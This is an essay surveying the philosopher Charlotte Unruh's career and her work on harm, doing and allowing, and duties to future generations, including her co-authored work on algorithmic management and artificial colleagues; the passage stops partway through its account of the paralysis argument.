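# Charlotte Unruh: career and philosophy of harm, doing and allowing, and duties to future people

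## Career, collaborators and work on technology

Charlotte Franziska Unruh is a moral philosopher at the University of Southampton in England who works on the nature of harm and on duties to future generations. In most of her writing, she asks how much harms to people who do not yet exist count against what we do now.

Governments and firms face that question whenever they decide on climate policy, food systems or new technology, because these decisions can injure people who will live centuries from now. Moral philosophers have mostly studied harm through simpler cases, in which one person immediately hurts another and everyone knows what will happen. In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh thinks the present generation has special responsibilities toward future people because we bring them into existence. She rejects the view that they are like strangers in a distant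 galaxy who happen to lie within our reach.

Much of her work concerns the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing (DDA), the view that the moral reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm. For example, many people think a couple may spend their savings on a honeymoon, even though they allow harm by not using the money to relieve a stranger's poverty. Almost nobody thinks the couple may do harm by emptying a poor neighbour's bank account to pay for the trip, even if the neighbour ends up no poorer than the stranger.

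The harm-benefit asymmetry is the separate claim that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size. For example, the reason not to wreck someone's bicycle is stronger than the reason to give a bicycle to someone who has none. In her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), Unruh calls the two claims together the "constraint against doing harm", but in a 2023 article she uses that phrase for the DDA's claim alone. Both claims fit within non-consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act does not depend only on how good its consequences are.

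Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be among our most important moral aims today. It emerged from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and its advocates tend to ask which option will produce the best future. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing (DDA) will also want to know which options harm anybody, since the option that produces the best future may still harm someone. In a 2025 chapter, Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best.

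### The doctoral thesis

Unruh wrote about future people before she began her doctorate. The earliest publication on her page at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, is a 2016 article arguing that, in a rights-based approach to ethics, future generations are best understood as already having rights.

She wrote the thesis at Southampton from about 2017 to November 2020, on a full studentship from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder. In May and June 2018 she held a summer fellowship at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which she says has influenced her thinking about risk ever since.

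Unruh's two supervisors, Brad Hooker and Fiona Woollard, approached the subject differently. Hooker is known for rule-consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Woollard wrote one of the fullest recent defences of the doctrine of doing and allowing, and Unruh relies on her account of the distinction. In one case, an agent pushes a boulder, which crushes a victim. In another, the boulder is already rolling and the agent fails to stop it. On Woollard's account, the push is part of the causal sequence that leads to the death, while the failure to stop the boulder is relevant to that sequence but not part of it. If the agent must reach a hospital to save her own life, she may plausibly hurry past the rolling boulder, but pushing a boulder off the road and onto the victim to clear her way seems harder to justify.

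The thesis aimed to find out what theories of harm can tell us about real decisions with distant effects. There was reason to doubt that they could help, since the philosopher Ben Bradley had proposed that moral theory drop the concept of harm altogether, and the DDA's defenders had mostly discussed simple cases, such as those involving boulders, with one agent, one decision and a known result. Unruh identifies four ways in which harm to future people tends to differ from these cases. A large policy may change who is born, so that it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been (the non-identity problem). Long delays give agents repeated chances to undo what they began. The outcomes are uncertain. And some indirect effects are impossible to forecast, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

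The first half of the thesis tries to defend the concept of harm. It sets out the hybrid account, on which a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off or has less well-being than before, and adds an account of when behaviour counts as harming. The second half defends the doctrine of doing and allowing (DDA) against objections that all arise from messy, realistic cases. In some cases, people start a harmful process and then fail to stop it, which raises the question of whether they have done harm or allowed it. In others, people impose a risk and later offset it. The most serious objection comes from William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, who had argued that the DDA has deeply implausible implications once we count the remote and unpredictable harms that result from ordinary actions.

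The two halves are more independent than this plan suggests. Unruh grants in a footnote that her account of harm does not need the DDA to be true, so a reader can accept the first half and reject the second. She also has an argument for readers who reject the DDA. On a prominent approach to moral uncertainty, a person should weigh how her options fare under each moral theory she finds at all credible. Anyone who gives even a small chance to deontology, the tradition of duties and constraints to which the DDA belongs, then has to find out what it implies for the far future. This is a good reason to do the research, but it leaves open how much weight the results should carry.

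### Munich, Oxford and back to Southampton

Unruh received her PhD in 2021. According to her University of Southampton staff profile, she then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Chair for International Relations at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). There she joined an attempt to build a scheduling algorithm that takes account of what workers want, led by the political scientist Tim Büthe and the logistics engineer Johannes Fottner. TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) funded the project and reported on a talk Unruh gave about it in May 2021, in which she contrasted the realistic role of AI in logistics with media stories about machines replacing human workers.

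From Munich she went to the University of Oxford as an Early Career Research Fellow at Corpus Christi College and the Institute for Ethics in AI, which is separate from the similarly named institute in Munich. Oxford's events page *Dr Charlotte Unruh* lists her as hosting events from November 2022 to November 2023. She returned to Southampton in 2024 as a Lecturer in Philosophy, roughly the British equivalent of an assistant professor. She was still there in April 2026, when she gave an online talk, *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2026), for Trinity College Dublin and the University of Seville.

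Unruh writes about harm on her own, but most of her work on technology is co-authored. Her published work on AI is about who decides what people do at work, what they get out of doing it, and whom they do it with. It does not cover catastrophic risk from AI, which concerns many longtermists.

### Workers' autonomy and scheduling algorithms

Algorithmic management is the use of software to support or replace managers' decisions about tasks, shifts and teams. Unruh wrote *Human Autonomy in Algorithmic Management* (2022) with Fottner, Büthe and Charlotte Haid, an engineer on the Munich project. They developed a framework for thinking about autonomy at work and used it to discuss the risks and possible benefits of such software. They define autonomy as the control and discretion that workers have over their day-to-day work. By this definition, software could produce a convenient rota and still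 reduce workers' autonomy, if they helped make the old rota but have no say in the new one.

TUM's project page, *Human Preference-Aware Optimization System (HPAO)*, suggests this can be avoided with a system that assigns shifts and tasks according to employees' "non-invasively measured preferences", which may even strengthen their autonomy. Unruh later explained the prototype in *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), an essay for the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body. Workers state their preferences about tasks in several categories, which might include travel, where they can say whether they want jobs at other sites. They also distribute points to show how much each category matters to them, so a worker who cares most about avoiding travel puts most of her points there. The algorithm then looks for a schedule that gives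 people the shifts and workplaces they prefer, while ensuring that qualified staff cover every post and that workers rotate between tasks often enough to protect them from physical strain.

Unruh helped build the software, and much of the IFOW essay discusses why it may not be enough. A worker may care most about her shift pattern when the interface only lets her rank kinds of task. She may have had no say in whether her employer adopted the software, or for what purpose. Preferences also change, so a system trained on last year's answers can give workers what they no longer want. Somebody also has to decide whose preference takes priority when two conflict, and who is responsible when the schedule goes wrong.

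Her most interesting point concerns the word "measured", since software could infer a worker's preferences from data about her without ever asking. Unruh argues that even if the inference were perfectly accurate, the worker would have lost the act of choosing. Two workers might receive identical shifts, one because she asked for them and the other because a model predicted that she would like them, but only the first has exercised any control. This argument is loosely related to the DDA, since in both it matters how an outcome comes about as well as what the outcome is, though Unruh does not draw the connection herself. She advises involving workers in decisions about the technology from the beginning, and she calls piloting and evaluation vital.

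### Achievement and meaningful work

Automation can take away people's control over their work. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that it also threatens the meaning of work by opening up "achievement gaps". Gwen Bradford, whose account of achievement Unruh uses elsewhere, holds that a person achieves something when she goes through a difficult process that competently brings about a product. If a machine takes over part of the process, she deserves less credit for the result. Danaher and Nyholm argue that work becomes less meaningful when people achieve less through it.

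In her colloquium talk *Automation and meaningful work*, Unruh disputes the last step. She argues that meaning in life has a more substantive subjective element than philosophers commonly think, and that the meaningfulness of work can therefore vary independently of how much workers achieve. A baker whose new oven does the part that used to take skill achieves less than before, but he may find the early mornings and the regular customers just as absorbing. If his own engagement counts for enough, his work has not lost its meaning.

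This blocks an inference, but automation might still make work less meaningful in other ways. A view that gives more weight to the worker's own experience can easily identify some of them, such as boredom and isolation. The main question is how substantive this subjective element has to be, and Unruh needs a position between two extremes. If it were all there is to meaning, anyone content in a pointless job would have meaningful work, which many people would deny. If it is slight, achievement gaps are nearly as worrying as Danaher and Nyholm say.

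### Colleagues, human and artificial

Unruh has written papers on a subject related to isolation with Friedemann Bieber, a philosopher at the universities of Zurich and Groningen who had commented on drafts of her thesis. Other philosophers had already described two ways of being a good colleague: professional colleagues offer solidarity and recognition, while collegial friends offer emotional support and appreciate each other as particular people. In *Collegial Relationships and the Non-Monetary Goods of Work*, Bieber and Unruh (2025) add a third, collaboration. People who jointly commit to a goal, such as completing a surgical operation or a film, can gain a shared achievement and the experience of having worked for it together.

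Employers can organise work so that collegiality has little chance to develop. Bieber and Unruh call the result a "collegiality gap", and their main example is click work, in which people complete small tasks remotely through an online platform. In their view, a collegiality gap need not be an injustice, but it is a real loss that pay and hours do not capture. They thus treat shared achievement as a good of work. This is compatible with the talk on automation, because shared achievement can be worth having even if work can be meaningful without it.

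In *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues* (2025), Bieber and Unruh disagree with Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who argued in 2020 that robots can be good colleagues. Their "artificial colleagues" are AI systems, with or without a body, that form plans, act on them and interact with workers. Bieber and Unruh hold that such systems lack robust autonomy (an artificial colleague cannot decide to quit and change career), an inner life, and equal moral and political standing.

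They argue that solidarity can require setting one's own interests aside for someone else, and that a system whose overall goals come from its designers has no projects of its own to set aside. Recognition means most from someone who knows first-hand how hard the job is. The effect on shared achievement could go either way, because machines may remove some of the difficulty of teamwork but also bring new difficulties and make larger projects possible. None of these arguments depends on how well the systems perform their tasks.

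Danaher can reply with his view that being someone's friend means behaving consistently in certain ways, which a machine can do. Bieber and Unruh answer with *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero discovers that his friends are actors. His anger would be apt however well they had played their parts, because we want our friends actually to care about us. That seems right about friendship, but it counts against machines only if machines feel nothing. Bieber and Unruh treat this point briefly. They admit they cannot prove that machines feel nothing, and observe that nobody can prove it of rocks or paintings either. Rocks, however, do not behave as though they had feelings, and a sceptic would want to know how much such behaviour should count as evidence.

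They also consider systems that really have inner lives, and expect these to fall short too, because a being that detects radiation, cannot taste and occupies several bodies at once would share little of our experience. This argument is weaker than the first because it makes the shortfall a matter of degree. They accept that sniffer dogs can give some emotional support, because a dog's life is more like ours than a machine's is. An artificial mind might resemble us more or less than a dog does.

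Collegial relationships also matter to people outside them, according to Bieber and Unruh. Dealing with colleagues teaches people to compromise and get things done together, which makes them more effective citizens, and it brings together people who would not otherwise meet. A well-designed machine could teach those skills, but it could not provide the practice with a political equal that people get from an ordinary disagreement in the office. If managers control the machines and use them to watch the staff, people may also stop chatting and complaining to each other, and their relationships will suffer.

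Bieber and Unruh derive from this a rule for governments and industry leaders, the Principle of Strict Priority of Human Collegial Relationships. When policymakers consider how a policy will affect collegial relationships, they should give strict priority to the opportunity for good relationships among humans. If a government were deciding whether warehouses may bring in humanoid robots, the principle would rule out the argument that the robots adequately replace the human colleagues workers lose. It would not settle the decision, because efficiency, employers' freedom and many other considerations also count. Bieber and Unruh take no stance on whether AI will replace workers on a large scale, and think the principle would matter during a transition in any case.

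Nicholas Carroll objected that a principle of this kind guides action too little to serve as a governance principle, and he proposed an amended version. Bieber and Unruh replied in July 2025 with *Debating the Priority of Human Collegial Relationships*. Carroll has a point, since Bieber and Unruh's own warehouse example ends without a verdict. But a principle that rules out one bad argument still constrains the people who would have used it, and an employer who wanted to replace a team with software would probably use that argument.

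## What it is to suffer harm

If Ann throws a stone at Bob and breaks his nose, we can ask what makes Bob's condition a harm and what makes Ann's throw an act of harming. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that philosophers often conflate these questions. She uses "harm" to mean a bad state that someone is in, and "harming" to mean bringing such a state about. Ann cannot have harmed Bob unless he is in a harmed state, but he could be in that state without anyone having harmed him, for instance if he had walked into a door.

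Most of her defence depends on this distinction. The classic counterexamples to theories of harm describe a doctor or a rival doing something to somebody, and readers can easily mistake their judgement of what the agent did for a judgement of the victim's condition.

Unruh takes her tests for a theory of harm from Ben Bradley. The theory should count all real harms, and only those, as harms. It should also fit any view of what makes a life go well, such as pleasure or satisfied desire, and explain what all harms have in common. She is mainly interested in pro tanto harms, which are harms in some respect. A footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm.

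### Three accounts and the cases that trouble them

On the counterfactual account, the most prominent of the three, a person suffers harm if and only if some event occurs without which she would have been better off. Suppose Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had never tried them, so the account implies that Robin suffers harm. Most of us would say he has only missed out on a present. Justin Klocksiem has defended the account against this kind of case, but the Uppsala philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) dispute his defence in *Doing Harm*.

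The counterfactual account also misses some real harms. In Unruh's case Pre-emption, Al breaks Tim's nose, but if Al had not been there, someone else would have broken it. The account could still count this as a harm if Tim's nose would have been fine without some other event, such as his decision to go to the pub. Unruh therefore stipulates that Tim's nose breaks in every nearby possibility, and the account then implies that he suffers no harm. The stipulation is far-fetched, but I think Unruh is right that whether a broken nose is a harm should not depend on whether it was avoidable.

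Unruh thinks the counterfactual account seems so plausible because it identifies who made a difference to an outcome, which is a large part of finding out who is responsible for it. In her view, it is a fairly good theory of harming that people have used as a theory of harm.

On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than before. Philosophers tend to dismiss this account quickly because of cases such as a doctor giving a dying patient a drug that slightly slows her decline. The patient is worse off after the drug than before it, so the account seems to imply that the doctor harmed her. Unruh replies that the patient does suffer harm, since her health is getting worse, but that it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed her. I think this fully answers the objection.

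She has no such answer to Bad Start in Life, in which a patient was born with a painful condition. The patient has never been better off, so the temporal account implies that there is no harm, however bad the pain is.

That patient is no problem for the non-comparative account, on which a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off. But the account fails for a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent and not badly off, though she has lost something. Seana Shiffrin, who defends a non-comparative account, seems willing to accept that such people suffer no harm. Unruh objects that losses generally give people a claim to compensation, unlike gifts they never received, and that harm is the natural explanation of the difference.

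In her thesis, Unruh also considers setting the threshold higher, so that anyone below some positive level of well-being suffers harm. This doesn't help much, because a billionaire who loses half her fortune is still above any sensible threshold, and a threshold high enough to count her as harmed would count almost everyone else as harmed too.

### The hybrid account

The temporal account fails on people who start badly, and the non-comparative account fails on people who lose something and are still doing well. Unruh's proposal is to combine them. Let W be a person's level of welfare, T a fixed threshold and C a level for comparison. Then she suffers harm if and only if

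W < T or W < C.

This formula covers a family of theories. In Unruh's version, T is the neutral level, at which life is going neither well nor badly for the person, and C is how she was doing earlier. Unruh calls welfare above the neutral level well-being and welfare below it ill-being. Her final account is that a person suffers harm if and only if (i) she is in a state of ill-being or (ii) she has less well-being than she had before. The patient with the bad start and Tim, with his broken nose, meet the first condition, the professor meets the second, and Robin meets neither.

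Unruh answers the objection that these are just two theories joined by an "or" by arguing that in both kinds of case the person's actual welfare is adversely affected. Robin's actual welfare is not. He is only worse off than he would have been if he had got the clubs. She limits the second condition to well-being for the same reason, so that one condition covers having something bad and the other covers losing something good.

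Many readers will resist the account's implication that Ann does not harm Bob in Lottery Ticket, where she prevents him from buying a ticket that would have won. Bob is not badly off, and he is no worse off than he was, so he suffers no harm and Ann cannot have harmed him. Unruh accepts this. Ann has actively prevented a benefit, which can be objectionable without being harming. To show that our discomfort is about Ann, Unruh changes the story so that Bob regularly spends money on lotteries and Ann persuades him to pay it into his pension instead. Bob ends up in the same state as in the original case, but this no longer seems like a case of harm.

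Preventing help can be a harm when the person is already suffering. If Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, she plausibly harms him, because he stays in a state of ill-being for longer. She would only prevent a benefit if she stopped the van bringing his Christmas present.

The opposite worry is that too much counts as harm on this account. Suppose a fairy gives Cinderella a potion that greatly reduces a terrible toothache but does not end it. Cinderella still counts as suffering harm, although the fairy has obviously done her good. Unruh adds a matching account of benefit, on which a person enjoys a benefit if and only if she has well-being or has less ill-being than before. Cinderella therefore suffers a harm because her tooth still hurts, and enjoys a benefit because it hurts less. The professor also suffers a harm and enjoys a benefit, because she has lost some ability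 but has plenty left.

### Measuring harm

A theory of harm meant to guide decisions must include an account of how bad a harm is. Unruh tentatively suggests that the severity of a loss depends at least on its size and how long it lasts. The simplest measure multiplies the two, though she calls this overly simple. If someone's well-being falls from 100 to 50 and stays there for ten years, the severity is 50 lost units times 10 years, or 500.

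Unruh shows that overall harm can't be calculated by counting losses and ill-being as harms, counting gains and well-being as benefits, and adding them up. Suppose Ann's welfare has dropped from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Ann has lost 10 units and has 5 left, so her sum is −10 + 5 = −5. Bob's sum is also −5. By this method, Ann and Bob are equally harmed overall, although Ann's life is going well and Bob's is going badly.

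The sum is wrong because Ann's loss is measured from her earlier level of welfare, while Bob's suffering is measured from the neutral level. Unruh concludes that we should keep two balances, one for how well someone is doing and one for how much her welfare has changed.

That seems right, but it leaves open how to weigh a loss of well-being against ill-being. The thesis compares someone whose ill-being has always been −20 with someone whose well-being has dropped from 1,020 to 1,000. If a unit of loss counts the same as a unit of ill-being, they suffer equally severe harms, which is hard to believe. In the thesis, Unruh left the relative weights to future research, and the later article does not provide them. A health service that could help only one of these people would need some way to rank the two harms.

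### Temporary benefits

In *Unruh's Hybrid Account of Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) argue that Unruh's account implies harm where there is none. Unruh (2024) replies in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, using a simplified version of their case. Cesar's well-being is at 0 and will stay there unless he takes a pill. If he takes it, his well-being rises to 10 for a while and then drops to 1 for good. On Unruh's account, he suffers harm when he drops from 10 to 1, because he has less well-being than before. The critics find this absurd because they see nothing bad about the pill or its effects.

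Unruh replies that Cesar does suffer a harm when he drops, but that the beneficial pill does not harm him. If he had been going to stay at 10 and a different pill had lowered him to 1, everyone would call that a harm, and his levels over time would be exactly the same as in the original case. The beneficial pill causes his rise, and he drops because its effect wears off. Similarly, a painkiller does not cause the headache that returns afterwards.

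I find the first part persuasive, though it makes harm very common. Anyone who comes home from a wonderful holiday suffers harm on this view. Unruh can accept this, because she thinks a normal and expected harm that wrongs nobody has limited moral significance.

The second part is weaker. Honma (2026), in *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討* ("A Critical Examination of the Hybrid Account of Harm"), points out that Carlson and his colleagues meant the drop to be one of the pill's effects. If the original case is unclear on this, it is easy to write a clearer one in which the pill itself first raises Cesar's well-being and then lowers it.

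The size of the gains and losses also raises a problem. Suppose the high lasts one year and Cesar then lives for twenty years at 1. On the simple measure, he gains 10 × 1 = 10 and then loses 9 × 20 = 180, which makes taking the pill seem like a terrible idea. Unruh answers that when Cesar decides whether to take it, he should compare his later level with his starting level of 0, and on that comparison he gains.

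Honma develops an objection from Carlson and his colleagues to using the starting point as the baseline. He changes the timing of the harmful pill, so that Cesar takes it while he is still at 0. Cesar then rises to 10 for unrelated reasons, and the pill later pulls him down to 1, where he stays. Measured from the moment he took the pill, he has gained 1, although the pill clearly made him lose 9. Unruh says only that the right baseline varies with context, so she can choose a different one here. But the obvious reason to do so is that Cesar would have stayed at 10 without the pill, which is the kind of counterfactual comparison she wanted to keep out of the theory of harm.

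### Death

The critics also object that the account cannot explain why death is a harm. If an assassin painlessly kills someone who would otherwise have had a long and happy life, the victim no longer has any level of welfare, so the victim's welfare is neither below neutral nor lower than before. Neither condition applies, so the account implies that the assassin has not harmed the victim. Carlson and colleagues call this "highly counterintuitive".

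Unruh offers three replies without committing to one. The most concessive is that death is, strictly speaking, the prevention of benefits. This fits the common view that death is bad because it deprives people of the rest of their lives. She suggests that we call death a harm partly because killing is such a grave wrong, and perhaps also because people are entitled to their continued lives.

Honma objects that this grants the critics' point. It also cannot explain why death seems to be a harm to a young person who dies of disease, since nobody has wronged them or taken what was theirs.

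Alternatively, Unruh suggests, a person who is about to die has already lost the prospect of a continued life, and a flourishing life with that prospect is better than one without it. On this view, the person's well-being drops before death. Honma tests this with two sleeping people, one given a lethal drug and the other a harmless fake. Just after the dose, both are sleeping peacefully, and it is odd to say that one of them is already doing worse. A simple hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, could not say that one is doing worse, so Unruh cannot give this reply and remain neutral between theories of welfare.

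Her last suggestion is to follow Elizabeth Harman and put death on a list of things that are bad in themselves. This has the same drawback, and it also requires a reason for including death, since otherwise one could avoid any counterexample by adding to the list.

In my view, the objection succeeds against the account as it stands. The first reply fits best with the rest of Unruh's theory, but it causes a problem for her work on the doctrine of doing and allowing (DDA). The DDA is a principle about harm, and its standard examples are killings. If a painless death is not a harm, then killing someone painlessly is not doing harm, and she would need a further principle against actively preventing benefits to cover such killings.

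Both objections rest on a disagreement about where to begin. Carlson and colleagues remark that nobody would try to understand kicking by first developing a theory of the state of being kicked. Unruh answers that she wants to study harm and harming separately, and that you cannot have blinded someone who is not blind. The comparison with blindness suits her argument because people can be blind without anyone having blinded them. The dispute is almost entirely about whether harm is more like blindness or more like being kicked.

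### Disunity and indeterminacy

Honma, a philosopher at Hitotsubashi University whose critique appeared in a Hokkaido University journal in June 2026, adds two objections that are more structural.

One objection returns to the suspicion that the account is two theories in one. According to Unruh, all harms have in common that welfare is "adversely affected". But Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, also analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being, and as Honma reads them, they count leaving someone worse off than she would have been as harm. If the phrase fits both accounts, it is too loose to explain what harms have in common. Honma also invents an implausible theory on which people suffer harm if their welfare is at or below −100 or has fallen by at least half. Welfare is adversely affected in both cases, so this theory would count as unified too.

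I think this is a good objection. Unruh can say that her two conditions cover every adverse effect on actual welfare and that the silly theory leaves some out. But then the word "actual" excludes Robin and the assassin's victim, so she has to explain why only actual levels matter without relying on her verdicts about those cases. If she can't, she could still argue that getting the cases right matters more than unity, but that defence depends on how good her answer about death is.

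The other objection concerns people who are in both states at once, like the professor. Unruh accepts that there may be no straightforward answer to whether such a person is harmed or benefited overall. Honma finds this odd in itself, and also thinks that if it is indeterminate whether someone suffers harm, it is indeterminate whether the act that put her in that state harmed her, and then perhaps also whether the act was wrong.

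This worries me less, because we can often judge an act without deciding whether the state it leaves someone in is good or bad overall. Whoever gave the professor the drug caused her to lose some intelligence but did not cause her to have the intelligence she kept, so we can say that he harmed her and did not benefit her. Unruh argues similarly about a potion with mixed effects, using counterfactual facts to settle whether it benefits the person who drinks it.

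### Harming, and people born into bad conditions

That move needs a theory of harming, which Unruh gives in the thesis but not in the published articles. On this theory, which Unruh calls the two-dimensional view, we have a harm-based reason against an act if it makes a difference to whether someone suffers harm, or if it causally contributes to the harm in the way that doing harm does, or both. An act that meets one condition usually meets the other, but not always.

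| | Makes a difference | Makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Does harm | Anne punches Joe and breaks his nose | Adam shoots Victor, whom Barney was about to shoot anyway |
| Does not do harm | Claire could stop the only gunman and does nothing | Mary paints a cookie jar blue while someone else empties it |

Adam's case shows why causing matters, since he plainly has a reason not to shoot Victor even though Victor will die either way. To show why making a difference matters, Unruh describes a case in which Claire can stop only one of two gunmen, and either one's shot would kill Victor. If she does nothing, her causal relation to the death is the same as when there was one gunman, but she has not allowed Victor to be killed, because she could not have prevented it.

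Unruh thinks harm-based reasons are strongest when an act both does harm and makes a difference. When an act does only one of these, she presumes that the two count equally, but she allows the balance to shift with context, such as how burdensome it would be for the agent to avoid the harm.

The two-dimensional view fits badly with her later reply about Cesar. Without the pill he would have stayed at 0 and never suffered a drop, so taking it makes a difference to whether he suffers harm, and the view gives him a harm-based reason against taking it. The benefits can outweigh that reason, but even an outweighed reason is more than she conceded in 2024.

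The view handles the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, better. In his example, a community chooses a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands of people. A safe policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, and the victims would never have existed. The risky policy has not made them worse off than they would have been, so on a purely counterfactual view it has not harmed them.

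Unruh argues that this is absurd, using a case she calls Shuffle Policy. Suppose a government follows every decision that affects the future with harmless measures that change who will be born, such as moving public holidays and television schedules. On the counterfactual view, harm to future people would then give the government no reason to limit its pollution, even though the pollution would still be harmful.

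On Unruh's account, the injured in Parfit's example are in a state of ill-being, and the policy causally contributed to it. This gives a harm-based reason against the policy, whoever the victims turn out to be. The same goes for a child born with a painful condition, even if her life is good overall, because the pain is still a harm in one respect. But since the policy makes no difference to these particular people, the reason is presumably weaker than it would be if they were going to exist anyway. The account covers the injured more easily than the dead, for the reasons given above.

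Unruh's account gives less protection to future people who are born into conditions that are worse than ours but not bad. Suppose people today have a well-being level of 80, and we use up resources so that our descendants are born at 40 and stay there. Our descendants have no ill-being and have lost nothing, so they suffer no harm. If we cut the well-being of living people from 80 to 40, those people would suffer serious harm. Unruh accepts this asymmetry and concludes that if we owe future people a standard of living as good as ours, the duty must come from justice or beneficence.

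This is a large concession for a theory meant to help with climate change and other long-term decisions. If each generation were born slightly worse off than the last and then stayed at that level, well-being could sink to the neutral level without anyone suffering harm.

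## Doing and allowing harm in the long term

If a coal plant injures people a century from now, Unruh's hybrid account can explain why their condition is a harm. A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing (DDA) also needs to know whether the people who built the plant did that harm or merely allowed it. The answer is usually obvious with a boulder, but harms in the distant future seldom come about so directly.

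### Failing to stop what one has started

Suppose an agent poisons a teapot in the morning, and her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she stays silent, she does what the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna call "letting oneself do harm".

Two common judgements about such cases support opposite conclusions. If the agent can either warn her victim or save two strangers from drowning, most people think she should warn the victim. This suggests that staying silent is like killing him, since she should normally save two people rather than one. But suppose two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over a stranger. Most people think she must not do it, which suggests that staying silent is only like letting someone die.

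In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh argues that climate change has the same structure. A government that funds coal-fired power stations starts a process that will take decades to injure anyone. If the same government can still prevent the injuries fifty years later and does nothing, it lets itself do harm. Its members will have changed, but Unruh thinks some institutions last long enough to answer for what they did earlier. If the agent is "developed nations", the agent that emitted the carbon still exists, so rich countries can't simply say that past generations caused the problem and that they need only keep their own emissions low.

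One could treat the poisoning and the silence as a single act of doing harm, extended over time. One would then have to explain why the agent may not run over the stranger, and could say that we have more control over what we do now than over what we did earlier. Unruh thinks this explains too little, because the same pattern appears when all the harmful acts are in the future. Suppose an agent knows that she will endanger five people, and will then press a button that saves them by killing someone else. It seems permissible for her to disable the button now.

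Another option is to add a third category, "dallowing", with a moral status between doing and allowing. Unruh rejects this option because it does not settle how much harder dallowing is to justify than allowing, and because the doctrine of doing and allowing (DDA) explains less if more cases fall outside it.

Unruh tentatively favours calling these cases non-standard allowing. The agent must not run over the stranger, because that would be doing harm. She must warn her victim before she helps anyone else, because she has special obligations to people she has wronged. Hanna had rejected this explanation because it does not seem to cover future wrongs. A violent sleepwalker should buy an expensive drug to control his condition, even if the money would do more good at a charity, though he has not wronged anyone yet. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we will foreseeably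 wrong. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could save a life elsewhere.

This works well for the poisoner but less well for climate change, since people who burned coal before anyone understood the danger may not have wronged anybody. Unruh suggests that even a blameless agent, who poisoned the tea because a victim had mislabelled the jar, takes on special obligations when she learns what she has done. That is plausible, but the agent's obligations then seem to come from having caused the danger, and the appeal to wronging was meant to explain why causing a danger should matter so much.

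### Offsetting risks

Most people whose actions might hurt others know only that they have raised a risk, unlike the poisoner, who knows what her poison will do. In her thesis, Unruh extends the doctrine of doing and allowing to cases of risk. She claims that, for any probability p, the reason against an act with probability p of doing harm is stronger than the reason against an act with probability p of merely allowing harm. This leaves open how the doctrine applies to people who raise a risk and then lower it.

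Clara has an app that tracks every risk she imposes on others. When she drives home after drinking, the app changes her other behaviour, for instance by buying more fair-trade products, until her total risk of doing harm is back where it was. If the DDA only required people to minimise the harm they do over time, it would give Clara no reason not to drive, even though the fair-trade purchases do not protect the pedestrian she might hit.

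Anna owns a factory that puts w units of toxic waste into a river containing t units in all, and the residents' risk is roughly proportional to t. She now releases n more units and filters n units out at the same time. Her share of the waste is

(w + n − n)/t = w/t,

which is what it was before. If the DDA applied to each choice separately, it would give Anna a reason against the extra release, although no resident is ever in greater danger.

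On Unruh's relation-centred view, an agent has a reason against behaviour that makes her more likely to do a particular harm to a particular victim. This counts against Clara's drive but not against what Anna does. Anna would have such a reason if she filtered the water along only one bank, because people on the other bank would be at greater risk. She would also have one if she cleaned the air instead of the water, because each resident would face more danger from one source and less from another. The view therefore forbids trading risks between people or between kinds of harm, unless some stronger reason favours the trade.

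Unruh gives carbon offsetting as a real example of what Anna does, but not every scheme fits. She says in a footnote that paying for reforestation may amount to preventing someone else from raising the risk, which might not satisfy the constraint. Trees also take decades to absorb carbon, while Anna's filter works immediately.

### The paralysis argument

Unlike Anna's waste, the distant effects of an ordinary errand cannot be measured. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use such effects in *The Paralysis Argument* to argue that the usual non-consequentialist principles forbid almost everything we do.

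Their main example is a drive to the supermarket. The driver slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the drive. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand involve a death. At those rates, roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. Each drive has a significant chance of changing who is born, and the effects multiply over the generations, so some people will die and others will live because of it.

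The moral part of the argument needs six premises:

1. If the driver goes out and someone dies as a distant result, she has done harm. If she sits still at home and someone dies as a result, she has merely allowed it.
2. The DDA is true.
3. The harm-benefit asymmetry is true as well, so the lives that the drive saves do not make up for the lives it costs.
4. The reason to benefit people actively is no stronger than the reason to let benefits reach them.
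5. The driver has no more reason to expect unforeseeable harms or benefits from going out than from staying in.
6. The distant effects matter far more in total than groceries or any other foreseeable benefit.

MacAskill and Mogensen support the third premise with a thought experiment about a pair of magic dice. Anyone who rolls them gets a dollar, and the roll either saves a life or kills someone. Most non-consequentialists would refuse to roll. For the fourth premise, they imagine that you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. You should let the other person save the five, so doing the good yourself carries no special weight.

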